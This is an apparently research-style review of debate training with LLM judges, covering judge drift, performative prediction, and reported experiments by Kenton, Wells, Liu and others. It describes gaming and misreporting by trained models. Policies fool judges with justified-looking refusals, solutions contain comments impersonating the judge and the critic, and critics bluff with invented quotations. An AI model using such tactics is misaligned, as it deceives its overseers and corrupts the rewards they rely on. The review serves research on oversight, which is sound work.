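In an invented example, the longer argument is right in 620 of 1,000 debates, perhaps because there is usually more to say for a true answer. A judge that uses only length minimises its loss by giving the longer side a probability of 0.62. Its average loss is 0.664, compared with 0.693 for a judge that gives both sides 0.5.

The longer side now receives a reward of 0.62 and the shorter side 0.38. A debater that goes from being shorter to being longer gains 0.24, whichever answer it defends. Both debaters therefore add words until they fill the space allowed, and the small differences in length that remain are accidental. In the next 1,000 debates, the longer argument is right in only 500. The judge still gives it 0.62, and its loss rises to 0.723, worse than if it had ignored length. (If each debater had simply added the same number of words, the true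 side would still be longer in 620 debates and the cue would still work.)

What happens next depends on the labels the judge retrains on:

| Labels used for retraining | Probability given to the longer side | Gain from being longer |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh labels on the new debates | 0.50 | 0 |
| Old and fresh labels together | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Old labels only | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| The judge's own verdicts, sampled from its probabilities | 0.62 | 0.24 |
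| The judge's own verdicts, always for the likelier side | Close to 1 | Close to 1 |

Fresh labels remove the reward for padding, but the debaters may keep padding because it doesn't lower their reward either. They would return to shorter speeches only if something else favoured them, such as a penalty for length or for moving far from the original model.

A judge trained only on old labels learns the same rule every time. It remains 62 percent accurate on the stored debates but is 50 percent accurate on current ones. Researchers can sometimes get more out of old labels by giving extra weight to examples that resemble the current outputs, a method that *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes for reward models. Suppose that in 100 of the original debates both sides had already used all the available space, and the longer argument was right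 in 50 of them. A judge trained mainly on those 100 would stop favouring length, although an estimate of how often the longer argument is right would have a standard error of five percentage points with so small a sample. The method can't help if no stored debate resembles the new ones.

The judge's own verdicts contain no new information about the truth. If the researchers sample labels from the judge's probabilities, the longer side wins 620 of the 1,000 labels and retraining doesn't change the judge. If they label each debate with whichever side the judge thinks likelier, the longer side wins all 1,000. Retraining then makes the judge almost certain that the longer side is right, although the longer side is right half of the time, and the reward for padding grows to nearly four times its original size.

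Drift can look like progress at first. Suppose the judge originally relied on evidence, which gives the right verdict in 600 debates in either batch. Switching to length raises that to 620 in the first batch, so a researcher who checks the new judge against current labels would approve the change. Accuracy falls only after the debaters respond, when judging by length gets 500 debates right and judging by evidence would still have got 600.

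### When repeated retraining settles

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) develops a general theory of models that change the data they are meant to predict. In one example, a bank scores loan applicants, who then change whatever the score depends on, such as their number of open credit lines. Debaters who pad their speeches similarly change what the judge sees without changing which answer is true.

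Perdomo and colleagues distinguish performatively stable models from performatively optimal ones. A stable model has the lowest possible loss on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. An optimal model has the lowest loss of any model when each is scored on the data that its own use would produce. In the evidence-flourish example, both rules are stable, but only checking evidence is optimal.

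Repeated retraining provably converges to a single stable model under three conditions. The loss must be smooth with constant β, and strongly convex with constant γ, which means that it curves upward by at least γ everywhere. The data must also respond weakly enough to the model that ε < γ/β, where ε bounds how far the data distribution moves per unit of change in the model's parameters. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that the guarantee disappears if any of these conditions fails. The losses of large neural networks are not strongly convex in their parameters, so the theorem does not guarantee convergence for a language-model judge.

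The length example shows what a strong response does. Let the judge give the longer side a probability of 0.5 + u, and suppose the longer side is then right with probability 0.62 − ku, where k measures how strongly the debaters respond. This assumes that they shorten their speeches again when the reward for length falls. Retraining on the latest debates gives

next u = 0.12 − k × current u.

If k is below 1, the judge settles at u = 0.12/(1 + k). In the example k is exactly 1, because a judge with u = 0.12 lowers the share from 0.62 to 0.50. The judge therefore alternates forever between giving the longer side 0.62 in one round and 0.50 in the next. Perdomo and colleagues construct a similar case in which retraining switches endlessly between 0 and 1.

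Keeping old data in the training set stops the cycle. In the two batches combined, the longer side wins 1,120 of 2,000 debates, so a judge trained on both gives that side a probability of 0.56. The debaters then pad about half as much, and the longer side is right 56 percent of the time. This matches the judge's estimate, so further training doesn't change it. A judge that could anticipate the debaters' response would choose about 0.54 instead, losing some predictive accuracy to discourage padding.

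The pace of updating matters because the data shift each time a new model is deployed. According to *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020), deploying new versions too eagerly can hamper convergence, while never deploying them rules out reaching a stable model. For a judge, this means choosing how many debates to collect before the debaters face the updated version.

### Judges facing newer models

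A judge's training data go out of date even when nobody is trying to exploit the judge. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured this by training judges on answers from one group of models and testing them on answers from another. On DeepScaleR, a set of olympiad-style math problems, the weaker, mostly older models solved 17 to 26 percent of problems at the first attempt, and the stronger models solved 42 to 50 percent. The judge saw one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model, and scored only if it picked the correct one in both orders of presentation.

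The experiment used three judges, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B, fine-tuned in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) taught the judge to imitate correct judgements written by GPT-4o, direct preference optimisation (DPO) taught it to prefer correct judgements to incorrect ones, and the third method combined the two. Every judge trained on the weaker models' answers scored 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points lower on the stronger models' answers.

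Singh and colleagues take these losses as evidence that judges generalise poorly to newer models, but untrained judges also did worse on the stronger models' answers. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B lost 3.0 points, Ministral-8B 4.7 and Mistral-24B 2.7. Much of the decline may therefore occur simply because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot.

Retraining gives clearer evidence, because it compares two judges on the same test. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers beat those trained on the weaker models' answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points when both judged the stronger models. The scores of Mistral-24B with the combined recipe show the pattern:

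| Mistral-24B judge | Accuracy on weaker models' answers | Accuracy on stronger models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 40.75% | 38.03% |
| Trained on weaker models' answers | 71.41% | 65.21% |
| Trained on stronger models' answers | 68.52% | 71.14% |

Each trained judge did best on the kind of answer it had trained on, which difficulty alone cannot explain. Moving to newer data changed performance on older answers relatively little, from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 2.1 across the nine combinations of model and recipe. The effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that depends more on knowledge, where retraining improved performance by 1.3 to 4.4 points.

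They also tried continuing to train an existing judge on the newer answers, which takes less compute than starting afresh and is closer to what a refreshed or co-trained judge would do. They conclude that this nearly eliminates the advantage of starting afresh, but their raw scores don't support that. With DPO, continued training raised accuracy on the stronger models' answers by 3.3 points for Llama and 0.7 for Mistral-24B, and didn't change it for Ministral. Training from scratch on the newer answers raised it by 7.0, 4.4 and 4.3 points respectively. The continued judges had only one pass through the new data, compared with three for the judges trained from scratch, so more training might have closed the gap. Still, a judge that updates a little at a time may keep much of its old rule.

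Nearly all the judges also did worse on questions they had not trained on, in one case by 10.2 points. If a co-trained judge repeatedly sees the same questions, its accuracy on them will be higher than its accuracy on other questions.

The models judged in this experiment were not trained to win the judge's approval. The results therefore show how ordinary progress in the models affects a judge. Debaters that search for the judge's weak points would probably do more damage.

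### Outputs that mislead several judges

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies against LLM judges. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers to general instructions from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to reproduce the scores. Some of these Qwen3 judges gave a score directly, while others, the reasoning judges, wrote out their thinking first. The researchers then froze each judge, trained policies to maximise its scores, and had gpt-oss-120b grade the results. Because the judges were frozen, any failure came from errors they already had before policy training began.

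Most policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually received the top score from the judge they trained with, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed the decline. Policies trained against reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to avoid the problem, since their scores from gpt-oss-120b also rose.

When the researchers read the outputs of a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained this way, they found that it had learned to decline requests and add text that made the refusals look correct to a judge. This tactic also worked on gpt-oss-120b, which the policy had never trained against, and kept working after the researchers rewrote the grading instructions to warn against it. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which compared the policy's answers with another model's on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark.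 GPT-4.1 gave the policy a score of 89.6 percent, while Deepseek-r1 scored 89.2 percent on the same test.

Retraining a judge on new labels corrects an error only if the source of the labels does not make the same error. If Liu and colleagues had retrained the small judge on new labels from gpt-oss-120b, those labels would have favored the misleading outputs.

The experiment also shows that a judge's accuracy on stored examples is a poor guide to how well it works as a source of rewards. A 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge with written grading criteria reached an agreement score of 89.7 out of 100 with gpt-oss-120b, but policies trained against it learned to exploit it and received low scores from gpt-oss-120b. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached only 85.9, yet policies trained against it scored well with gpt-oss-120b. This smaller judge had been trained on gpt-oss-120b's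 written reasoning as well as its scores. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without the written reasoning, the resulting policies again scored poorly with gpt-oss-120b.

### Updating a reward model alongside one policy

Would it help to update the judge as the policy learns? Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, tested this on mathematics problems with a single policy and no opponent. Their reward model reads the problem, a reference answer and the policy's solution, and estimates whether the solution is correct. At each training step, the policy writes 16 solutions and learns from the reward model's scores. A program then compares the final answers with the reference and picks out a correct solution, and another language model rewrites it so that it ends in a wrong answer. If R is the reward model's score, the update minimises

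−log σ(R(correct solution) − R(altered solution)),

where σ turns the difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. The reward model therefore learns to score the correct solution higher.

The program rejects many correct solutions because it cannot parse their format. In a preliminary test, it accepted 345 of 549 correct solutions, but only 15 of the 360 solutions it accepted were wrong. Hong and colleagues therefore used it to choose positive examples and used the reward model to score everything else.

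| Source of the policy's reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B, average accuracy | Llama-3.2-1B, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.93% | 38.50% |
| Frozen reward model | 38.91% | 24.80% |
| Checking program alone | 57.48% | 42.19% |
| Reward model updated at every step | 58.02% | 42.69% |

With the frozen reward model, both policies ended up worse than before training. (The five benchmark scores listed for the Qwen policy average 29.2 percent, not the reported 38.91, so its average may have fallen further than reported.) Around step 120, rewards climbed to nearly 1 while accuracy on a test set fell, which suggests that the policy had learned to exploit the reward model. When the reward model was trained too, average rewards stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept rising. The reward model's accuracy on a separate benchmark stayed near 89.7 percent throughout, with no sign of drift.

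Updating the reward model clearly reduced exploitation here, but the checking program alone came within about half a percentage point of the combined method. The experiment never updated the reward model without the program's help, so it cannot show that updating works without an outside check. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on tasks with clear criteria for correctness.

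*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied the slower schedule, in which the reward model is retrained between rounds. A larger reward model stood in for human labellers and compared new outputs in each of four rounds. Exploitation shrank from round to round, but the gains levelled off after three rounds, and some exploitation remained after the fourth. Within each round, the reward model and the labeller diverged again once the policy had moved far enough from the outputs the reward model had just learned from.

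Retraining on the labels from all rounds together gave the best results, ahead of retraining on only the latest labels or on a fixed-size sample. This fits the length example, where old data damped the cycle, though Wolf and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the larger amount of data.

Policies were slower to recover than reward models. Resetting the policy to its starting point before each round gave the most reliable results. When training continued from the latest policy, that policy had already learned to exploit the earlier reward model, and its average score from the stand-in labeller never rose above zero in the last two rounds. In debate, refreshing the judge might likewise require resetting the debaters to an earlier version, since new rewards may not undo the habits they learned under the old judge.

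It is less clear whether a reward model can improve by training on labels that the system generates itself. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) derives its labels from the policy's changing outputs, with no external feedback, and reports gains for both the policy and the reward model, which matches GPT-4o on a standard benchmark. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that self-generated rewards in a system called URPO often failed to produce a reliable evaluator without human preference data. Both findings can be true, since self-generated labels may help a reward model keep up with new kinds of output but cannot correct errors in the labels themselves.

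### Arguments for and against letting the judge adapt

The main argument for adapting the judge is that a fixed judge can keep rewarding the same error for as long as training lasts. The policies trained by Hong and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues found such errors within about a thousand steps, and neither a reference answer nor a larger judge prevented this. An adapting judge can stop rewarding an exploit once it shows up in the judge's labels. The survey on reward hacking describes APO, a method that trains the reward model against the policy's current outputs without needing new human labels at every step.

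Yet researchers can find errors more easily in a fixed judge. They can test it once and rely on the result for the whole run, whereas a test of a learning judge may be out of date by the next update. A learning judge that has just stopped relying on a bad cue may seem reliable until the debaters discover another. Progress is also harder to measure, since a debater's win rate can rise because its arguments improved or because the judge's standards changed.

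An adapting judge may also forget. If it learns to discount padding and then trains for a long time on debates without any, it gets no further practice at discounting it, and padding may work again. Continuing to train on stored debates guards against this but slows adaptation, as in the example where the judge trained on both batches still gave the longer side 0.56.

The case for updating the judge may be weaker in debate than in the experiments with one policy, because both debaters can use the same trick. If a frozen judge adds points in proportion to length and both debaters fill the space allowed, the points cancel and the verdict depends on the rest of their arguments. Updating the judge to ignore length would then change little.

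Some of the judge's errors do not cancel out, because one side can exploit them better than the other. A debater defending a false answer can invent convincing details, while one defending the true answer may have only a few dull facts. If the judge rewards vivid detail, giving the debaters opposing rewards will not remove the first debater's advantage, and a frozen judge will keep making the same error. A learning judge could correct it if its labels come from someone who isn't fooled by the same details.

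## Experiments with a judge that stays fixed while the debaters train

The oldest experiment with a frozen judge, by Irving and colleagues in 2018, used images of handwritten digits instead of language. Letting the debaters choose the six pixels the judge saw raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. With four pixels, accuracy rose more, from 48.2 to 85.2 percent. The debate figures count an image as a success only if the honest player could beat the liar no matter which of the nine wrong digits the liar defended, so they can be fairly compared with the judge's accuracy at its original task of naming one digit out of ten.

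The liar had to name its digit before anyone revealed a pixel. In a variant without this rule, where the liar won whenever the judge guessed wrong, the honest player's success rate fell to 74.4 percent with six pixels and 59.7 percent with four. Even with the rule, most successful lies passed a digit off as an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that this happened because players could reveal only non-zero pixels. If black pixels had been allowed, an honest player could have refuted a false 8 by revealing a black pixel where an 8 would be white.

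The players simulated ten thousand continuations before each move, with full access to the judge. The experiment therefore shows how a fixed judge performs against strong players, but not whether training would produce players that strong.

### A judge tuned on human verdicts

Arnesen and colleagues trained their debaters against a GPT-4-Turbo judge that they had fine-tuned on human verdicts and then frozen. They tuned it to correct the original model's overconfidence and its deference to consultants. At an earlier stage of the same project, NYU's Alignment Research Group found that the tuning raised the judge's accuracy on debates from 69 to 74 percent. It also lowered the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the judge's probability and the outcome, from 0.29 to 0.17. A judge that always answers 50 percent scores 0.25, which is better than the untuned model.

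The group also tried two tricks on the judge. In one, the debater for the wrong answer began and ended its speech by restating the question and its own answer. In the other, it closed with a line in the format of the judge's verdict, naming itself the winner. Both tricks raised the untuned judge's error rate by 10 percentage points, and neither worked on the tuned judge. Tuning on human verdicts also gave better-calibrated probabilities than tuning on the correct answers, probably because the people had stated their confidence, which the answer labels don't include.

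The debaters started from Llama-3-8B, a much weaker model than the judge, whose only disadvantage was that it couldn't read the story. Arnesen and colleagues first fine-tuned the Llama model on debates by people and by GPT-4, then had it debate itself. On each of its turns, the debater in training wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. A speech's reward was the judge's final confidence in that debater's side, averaged over the continuations.

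They then used a variant of direct preference optimisation that takes the size of the reward difference into account. If two speeches for the same side earned r₀ and r₁, the model learned to prefer the first with probability

σ(7(r₀ − r₁)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

For example, if one speech left the judge 80 percent confident and the other 60 percent, the target is σ(1.4), or about 0.80. Ordinary preference optimisation would use only the fact that the first speech was better. The judge's plain confidence also worked slightly better as a reward than its logarithm or log-odds. Models trained on the logarithm and log-odds won 41 and 42 percent of their debates against the model trained on plain confidence.

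With training, the debaters' estimated win rate against an average debater from the experiment rose from 31 to 67 percent. The judge's accuracy on debates between two copies of the same model also rose, by 4 percentage points, although nobody had rewarded the debaters for accuracy or trained the judge on their debates. Consultants became more persuasive too. The judge sided with them about 50 percent of the time, up from 36 percent, but its accuracy in consultancy did not improve.

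The difference may come from what the models learned to do. By the end of training, the debaters' speeches contained 96 percent more quoted words from the story than at the start. The consultants quoted 70 percent less, though this trend was barely significant, and their second speeches mostly repeated quotations from their first. Arnesen and colleagues also had an untrained GPT-4o judge the same models. Win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for the debaters and 0.51 for the consultants. The consultants had apparently learned what persuaded one particular frozen judge, whereas the debaters' methods also worked on another judge.

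Refutation, the mechanism that Irving and colleagues had emphasised, seems to have contributed little. When the judge read two consultants side by side, each arguing for one answer without seeing the other's speeches, it was right 75 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for debates. The judge was just as accurate after a single round of simultaneous speeches, in which nobody could reply, as after two rounds. In the earlier single-round experiments by NYU's Alignment Research Group, accuracy was indistinguishable between paired consultants and debaters, and it improved just as much with the models' skill. Much of the benefit therefore comes from hearing both sides. The best evidence that adversarial training has an effect is the difference between what debaters and consultants learned.

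### Debate against reward hacking

The experimenters assigned the sides in these story debates, so training could change how well the models argued but not which answers they gave. Kenton and colleagues used mathematics debates in which Alice writes her own solution, so training can make her better at mathematics or at fooling the judge. They wanted to know whether debate reduces reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward through the judge's errors while its real performance gets worse.

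The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school competition. The frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 66 percent of them itself. The policy, a larger model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers trained it under three reward rules and measured its accuracy on problems outside the training set:

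| Training | Alice's reward | Bob's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | Share r of eight judge votes, after the judge reads her solution | No Bob | 72.6% |
| Debate | Share r of eight judge votes, after the judge reads her solution and Bob's critique | 1 − r | 74.7% |
| True labels | 1 if her final answer matches the reference answer, otherwise 0 | No Bob | 77.3% |

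Players also lose reward for outputs in the wrong format and for critiques over a word limit, so their debate rewards add up to 1 only when both follow the rules.

Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with true labels. That gap is less than five points, and the true-label result comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87 percent probability that debate's peak is higher than the judge-alone peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

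After the peak, Alice's accuracy stayed near its best value with a critic, but fell without one even as her reward kept rising. A developer without labels couldn't tell when a run had peaked, so this stability matters more than the two extra points.

To see whether the judge was still doing its job, Kenton and colleagues tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP be the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong ones it rejects, FP the number of wrong ones it accepts and FN the number of correct ones it rejects. Then

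MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 if every verdict is right, −1 if every verdict is wrong, and 0 if the judge accepts correct and wrong solutions at the same rate. A judge that accepts nearly everything can still have high accuracy when most solutions are correct. For example, if 900 of 1,000 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 890 of those and 95 of the 100 wrong ones, its accuracy is 89.5 percent but its MCC is only about 0.10. If the set had 500 correct and 500 wrong solutions, and the judge were right on 89.5 percent of each, its MCC would be 0.79.

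The judge's MCC fell steadily without a critic but remained stable for much longer with one. Since the judge never changed, the solutions it read must have caused the fall. Alice had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an approving Bob. About 90 percent of her solutions contained such comments 30 percent of the way through training, and almost all did by 60 percent. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

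In one late solution, Alice counted the orders in which a secretary could type the letters left in a pile after lunch. She assumed that the ninth letter always came first, although it could have arrived later or been finished before lunch. She then wrote several lines praising her own reasoning and attributed them to Bob and the judge. The judge accepted her answer of 128.

Alice did not develop this habit in debates, though she still skipped steps and occasionally called a problem flawed. Bob learned to point out unjustified steps. He also learned to complain about ambiguous wording, such as a problem that didn't say whether a number had to be real, but these complaints rarely won him a majority of the votes.

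Some of debate's apparent resistance to hacking could be due to slower learning. For stability, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter in debate, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, so after the same number of steps she had probably changed less than in the runs without a critic. Slower learning would not explain debate's higher peak as easily.

### The critic's advantage

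These results depended on a word limit for Bob's critiques. In preliminary runs without one, his critiques became much longer, and because the judge favoured long arguments, he soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report in their own summary of the work that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. If the judge rejects nearly everything, Alice earns hardly more for a correct solution than for a wrong one, so she has little to learn from.

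They avoided this by limiting Bob's visible critique, but not his hidden reasoning, to 50, 100 or 150 words. At 150 words, he began using bold type and emphatic language and could occasionally dominate, though Alice's accuracy stayed stable. Kenton and colleagues consider judge hacking the default outcome of debate training with current models unless the designers restrict the players. However, Bob may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

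Bob has an advantage even though the debaters' rewards are opposed, because he reads Alice's solution before he writes and can tailor his attack to it, whereas she has to prepare for any attack he might make. Kenton and colleagues see some benefit in this imbalance, since it forces Alice to write an overwhelmingly convincing solution. They can accept a critic who lies if his presence improves the opening answer, because users would see only that answer, as in the 2018 proposal.

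In most runs, Bob had instructions to be honest and to confirm correct solutions. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. He behaved the same way when his instructions were to give the strongest evidence against Alice. His reward is 1 − r, so he gains nothing by admitting that Alice is right.

In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Bob began to bluff, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the problem, and he easily swayed the judge. When Alice could reply to the critique, the weakened judge supported almost the same accuracy as the normal judge did without a rebuttal. The normal judge had shown no benefit from a rebuttal in preliminary tests, probably because its verdicts were already reliable. Alice's rebuttals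 were not well reasoned either, as she answered Bob with capital letters and accusations of her own.

### Rising accuracy under a worsening judge

The concurrent study by Wells and co-authors also trained debaters on mathematics with reinforcement learning, but its judge became much less accurate. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, and the questions came from the two hardest levels of the MATH dataset. A proposer wrote a solution and a critic attacked it. In a longer version, the proposer replied and the critic had the last word. The main judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, but some runs used the debaters' starting model instead.

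The proposer and critic received opposing rewards based on the judge's verdict. They debated each question eight times, and the training algorithm subtracted the proposer's average reward over the eight debates from its reward in each one, then did the same for the critic. Each debater was therefore rewarded for doing better than in its other attempts at the same question.

With the Llama judge, the proposer became more accurate in both kinds of debate. It ended up more accurate than a proposer trained with the judge but no critic, but less accurate than one trained on true labels. In the longer debates, however, the judge's accuracy dropped sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. Often it first agreed that the solution looked correct, then changed its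 position in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

The proposer could keep improving under such a judge because correct solutions can still receive more reward on average than wrong ones. If the judge accepts a share a of correct solutions and a share b of wrong ones, the average reward is a − b higher for a correct solution. Suppose a falls from 0.9 to 0.3, b falls from 0.4 to 0.05, and 90 percent of solutions are correct. The judge's accuracy drops from 87 to 36.5 percent, but the difference in reward only halves, from 0.50 to 0.25. The algorithm subtracts the average reward, which cancels out the general increase in rejections. The learning signal is weaker but still favours correct solutions. It would disappear only if the critic could get correct and wrong solutions rejected equally often.

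The invented numbers show that the two findings are compatible, but they do not prove that the experiments went this way. The published curves come from one random seed, and the researchers had spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for the comparison without a critic. With the stronger judge, the results of the different kinds of training were hard to tell apart, because that judge classified solutions almost perfectly at the start. Even so, the critic gradually learned to make it reject correct solutions too.

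### Why the two results differ

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Competition problems; starting policy solves slightly under two thirds | Hard part of MATH; starting policy has little left to learn |
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, with short reasoning |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the debaters' starting model |
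| Limit on the critic | 50 to 150 visible words, unlimited hidden reasoning | 768 tokens for each piece of text, including reasoning |
| Proposer's accuracy | Rises, then holds | Rises |
| Judge's quality | Stable for much of training | Falls |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise task difficulty. Qwen could already solve most of the MATH questions and judge most of the solutions, and they think this led Wells and co-authors to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. When most solutions are correct, a critic has few real errors to find, so it can raise its reward mainly by inventing errors. On harder problems, it can more often get reward by finding real ones.

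Judge strength probably matters as well. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, bluffing appeared that resembled the behaviour of the critic facing the Llama judge. The same problem developed more slowly with the stronger Qwen judge. The word limit alone evidently wasn't enough to keep Bob honest in front of a weak judge.

Both studies found that the critic overpowers the judge if it can, so they disagree less about unrestricted critics than their headline results suggest. However, the proposer's accuracy collapsed in the unrestricted preliminary runs with Gemini and kept rising in the runs with Qwen. The studies used different models, problems, judges and limits, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. Training both sets of debaters against the same judge, with and without a word limit, would be more informative.

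### Whether the critic needs training

In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues trained Alice while a frozen model wrote the critiques. The results were similar to or worse than those from training without a critic, and they concluded that training Bob together with Alice is essential.

A 2026 study by Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on debate, suggests the opposite. Its researchers approximated training with best-of-n selection, which means generating several outputs from a model and keeping the one that scores best, and did not train any models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model, usually Qwen3.6-35B, judged every pairing of a solution with one of its critiques. The 28 problems covered programming, formal proofs in the language Lean, and ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles.

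This large pool lets the researchers calculate the effect of selection without generating new text. If a proposer draws n solutions at random, with replacement, from a pool of N and keeps the best, the solution with rank k (where N is the best) is chosen with probability

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With N = 50 and n = 10, the top solution's chance of being selected rises from 2 percent to about 18 percent. The same formula applies to the critic with the ranking reversed, because the critic's objective is a low score from the judge. The researchers first compute each solution's average score against the selected critiques, then use those averages to select among the solutions, so they can apply selection pressure to the proposer and critic separately.

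Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made the programming solutions less accurate, even as the judge accepted more of them. Adding an ordinary critic that had only been told to attack the solution stopped this. Selecting the best of ten critiques then barely changed the proposer's accuracy on any of the three kinds of problem. Adding a rebuttal improved results for programming problems and grid puzzles but worsened them for Lean proofs, and selecting the best rebuttals added little.

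Arcadia Alignment considers the question open. Its estimates become noisier as selection gets stronger, so they could miss a small benefit. Results also differed greatly between problems, which the averages don't show. On five of the ten programming problems, stronger selection helped because some critiques contained a specific input on which the program failed. On another problem, even the best of ten critiques contained no such input, and selecting for persuasiveness did harm.

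A later analysis separated two effects of sampling more critiques. Averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques helped substantially, apparently because it made the score less noisy. Picking the most damaging critique added little, except in programming debates with a rebuttal. Part of the apparent benefit of a strong opponent may therefore come from averaging over several critiques from an ordinary one.

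The two findings may both be right, because they involve very different amounts of optimisation pressure. A frozen critic and a frozen judge together form one fixed source of reward. Choosing the best of 20 solutions may not expose its flaws, but over a long training run the proposer can learn to exploit the same error on every problem. Kenton and colleagues suggest that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward will eventually exploit it unless something else intervenes. Arcadia Alignment likewise notes that training the critic might start to help only once the proposer has learned to exploit an untrained one, and that best-of-n selection can't find tricks that carry over between problems.

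Other explanations are possible. The critics in the best-of-n study wrote without hidden reasoning, and often raised several false objections before reaching a real one. Selecting among such critiques may provide little evidence about a critic that can think first and learn from its failures. Kenton and colleagues, meanwhile, give few details of their frozen critics, which may have been poorly suited to the task. A direct test would train one proposer against a frozen critic and another against a learning critic, with the same judge, for long enough that both proposers could find the judge's weaknesses.

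### What a frozen judge leaves untested

These experiments measure how much debaters can influence a judge whose rule stays the same, so they provide no evidence about judge drift or private codes.

These experiments also can't show whether training would stabilize if the judge were learning too. Kenton and colleagues matched versions of Alice from different points in training against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Alice kept improving for roughly the first 40 percent of training and Bob for the first 25 percent, after which neither improved consistently, and the researchers saw no clear cycles. This is encouraging for training two debaters with a fixed judge, but it is weak evidence about training with a learning judge, because an update to the judge could make either debater's old strategy effective again.

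Kenton and colleagues came closest to training a judge in an experiment that trained Bob on true labels while Alice stayed frozen. In one version, Bob classified her solutions as correct or wrong, and he learned to do this reasonably well on new problems. In the other, his reward depended on getting the frozen judge to reach the correct verdict, and he improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge was too noisy to learn from or too resistant to changing its verdict. Bob could evidently learn to recognise errors that he had trouble explaining to a fixed judge, so a judge able to learn might have made better use of his critiques. But because Alice was not adapting to Bob's verdicts, the experiment shows that labels can teach a model to judge a fixed set of solutions, not how long that skill would last once she started looking for its weaknesses.

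The word limits are a manual correction for one known bias, the judge's preference for long critiques. A judge trained on labelled debates might have learned to ignore length, and Bob could then have explained himself fully.

One result from the runs without a critic suggests that a judge trained together with the debaters might not need many labels. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, accuracy on new problems fell much more in training with true labels than reward did in training with the judge. They infer that ways of fooling a judge carry over between problems more easily than mathematical skill does. If debaters use the same trick on every problem, even a small sample of labelled debates should contain it many times, though the judge would still need new labels when the debaters switched to another trick.

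## Experiments in which the judge learns together with the debaters

In 2023, Bowman presented work in progress from Anthropic, an experiment that trained a judge and debaters in the same run. He credited it in his slides to Radhakrishnan and colleagues. It is still the fullest test of a co-trained judge in language-model debate, although it was short and later papers give conflicting accounts of what it found.

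### One run with two learners

The questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long passages, which Arnesen and colleagues later used for their story debates. Radhakrishnan cut each question to two possible answers and used 1,586 questions for training and 500 for validation. As in those debates, the judge could not read the passage. It saw only the question, the two answers and one speech in favour of each. A program compared every quotation with the passage and marked it as verified or unverified, and the judge was told to trust only verified ones.

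The debaters wrote their speeches without seeing each other's. In earlier attempts at Anthropic, models had failed to engage with their opponents over several rounds, so Radhakrishnan asked only for opening statements that addressed the most obvious counterarguments in advance. The experiment therefore tests what a judge can learn from two competing speeches and provides little evidence about refutation.

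A single model based on Claude 2 wrote both speeches. The judge, also based on Claude 2, produced a raw score, or logit, for each answer. Debater A's reward was A's logit minus B's, and debater B's reward was the negative of that. If p is the judge's probability for A, A's reward equals log(p / (1 − p)), which is 1.39 when p is 80 percent and 4.60 when p is 99 percent. Unlike the plain confidence that Arnesen and colleagues used, this reward grows without limit as p approaches 1.

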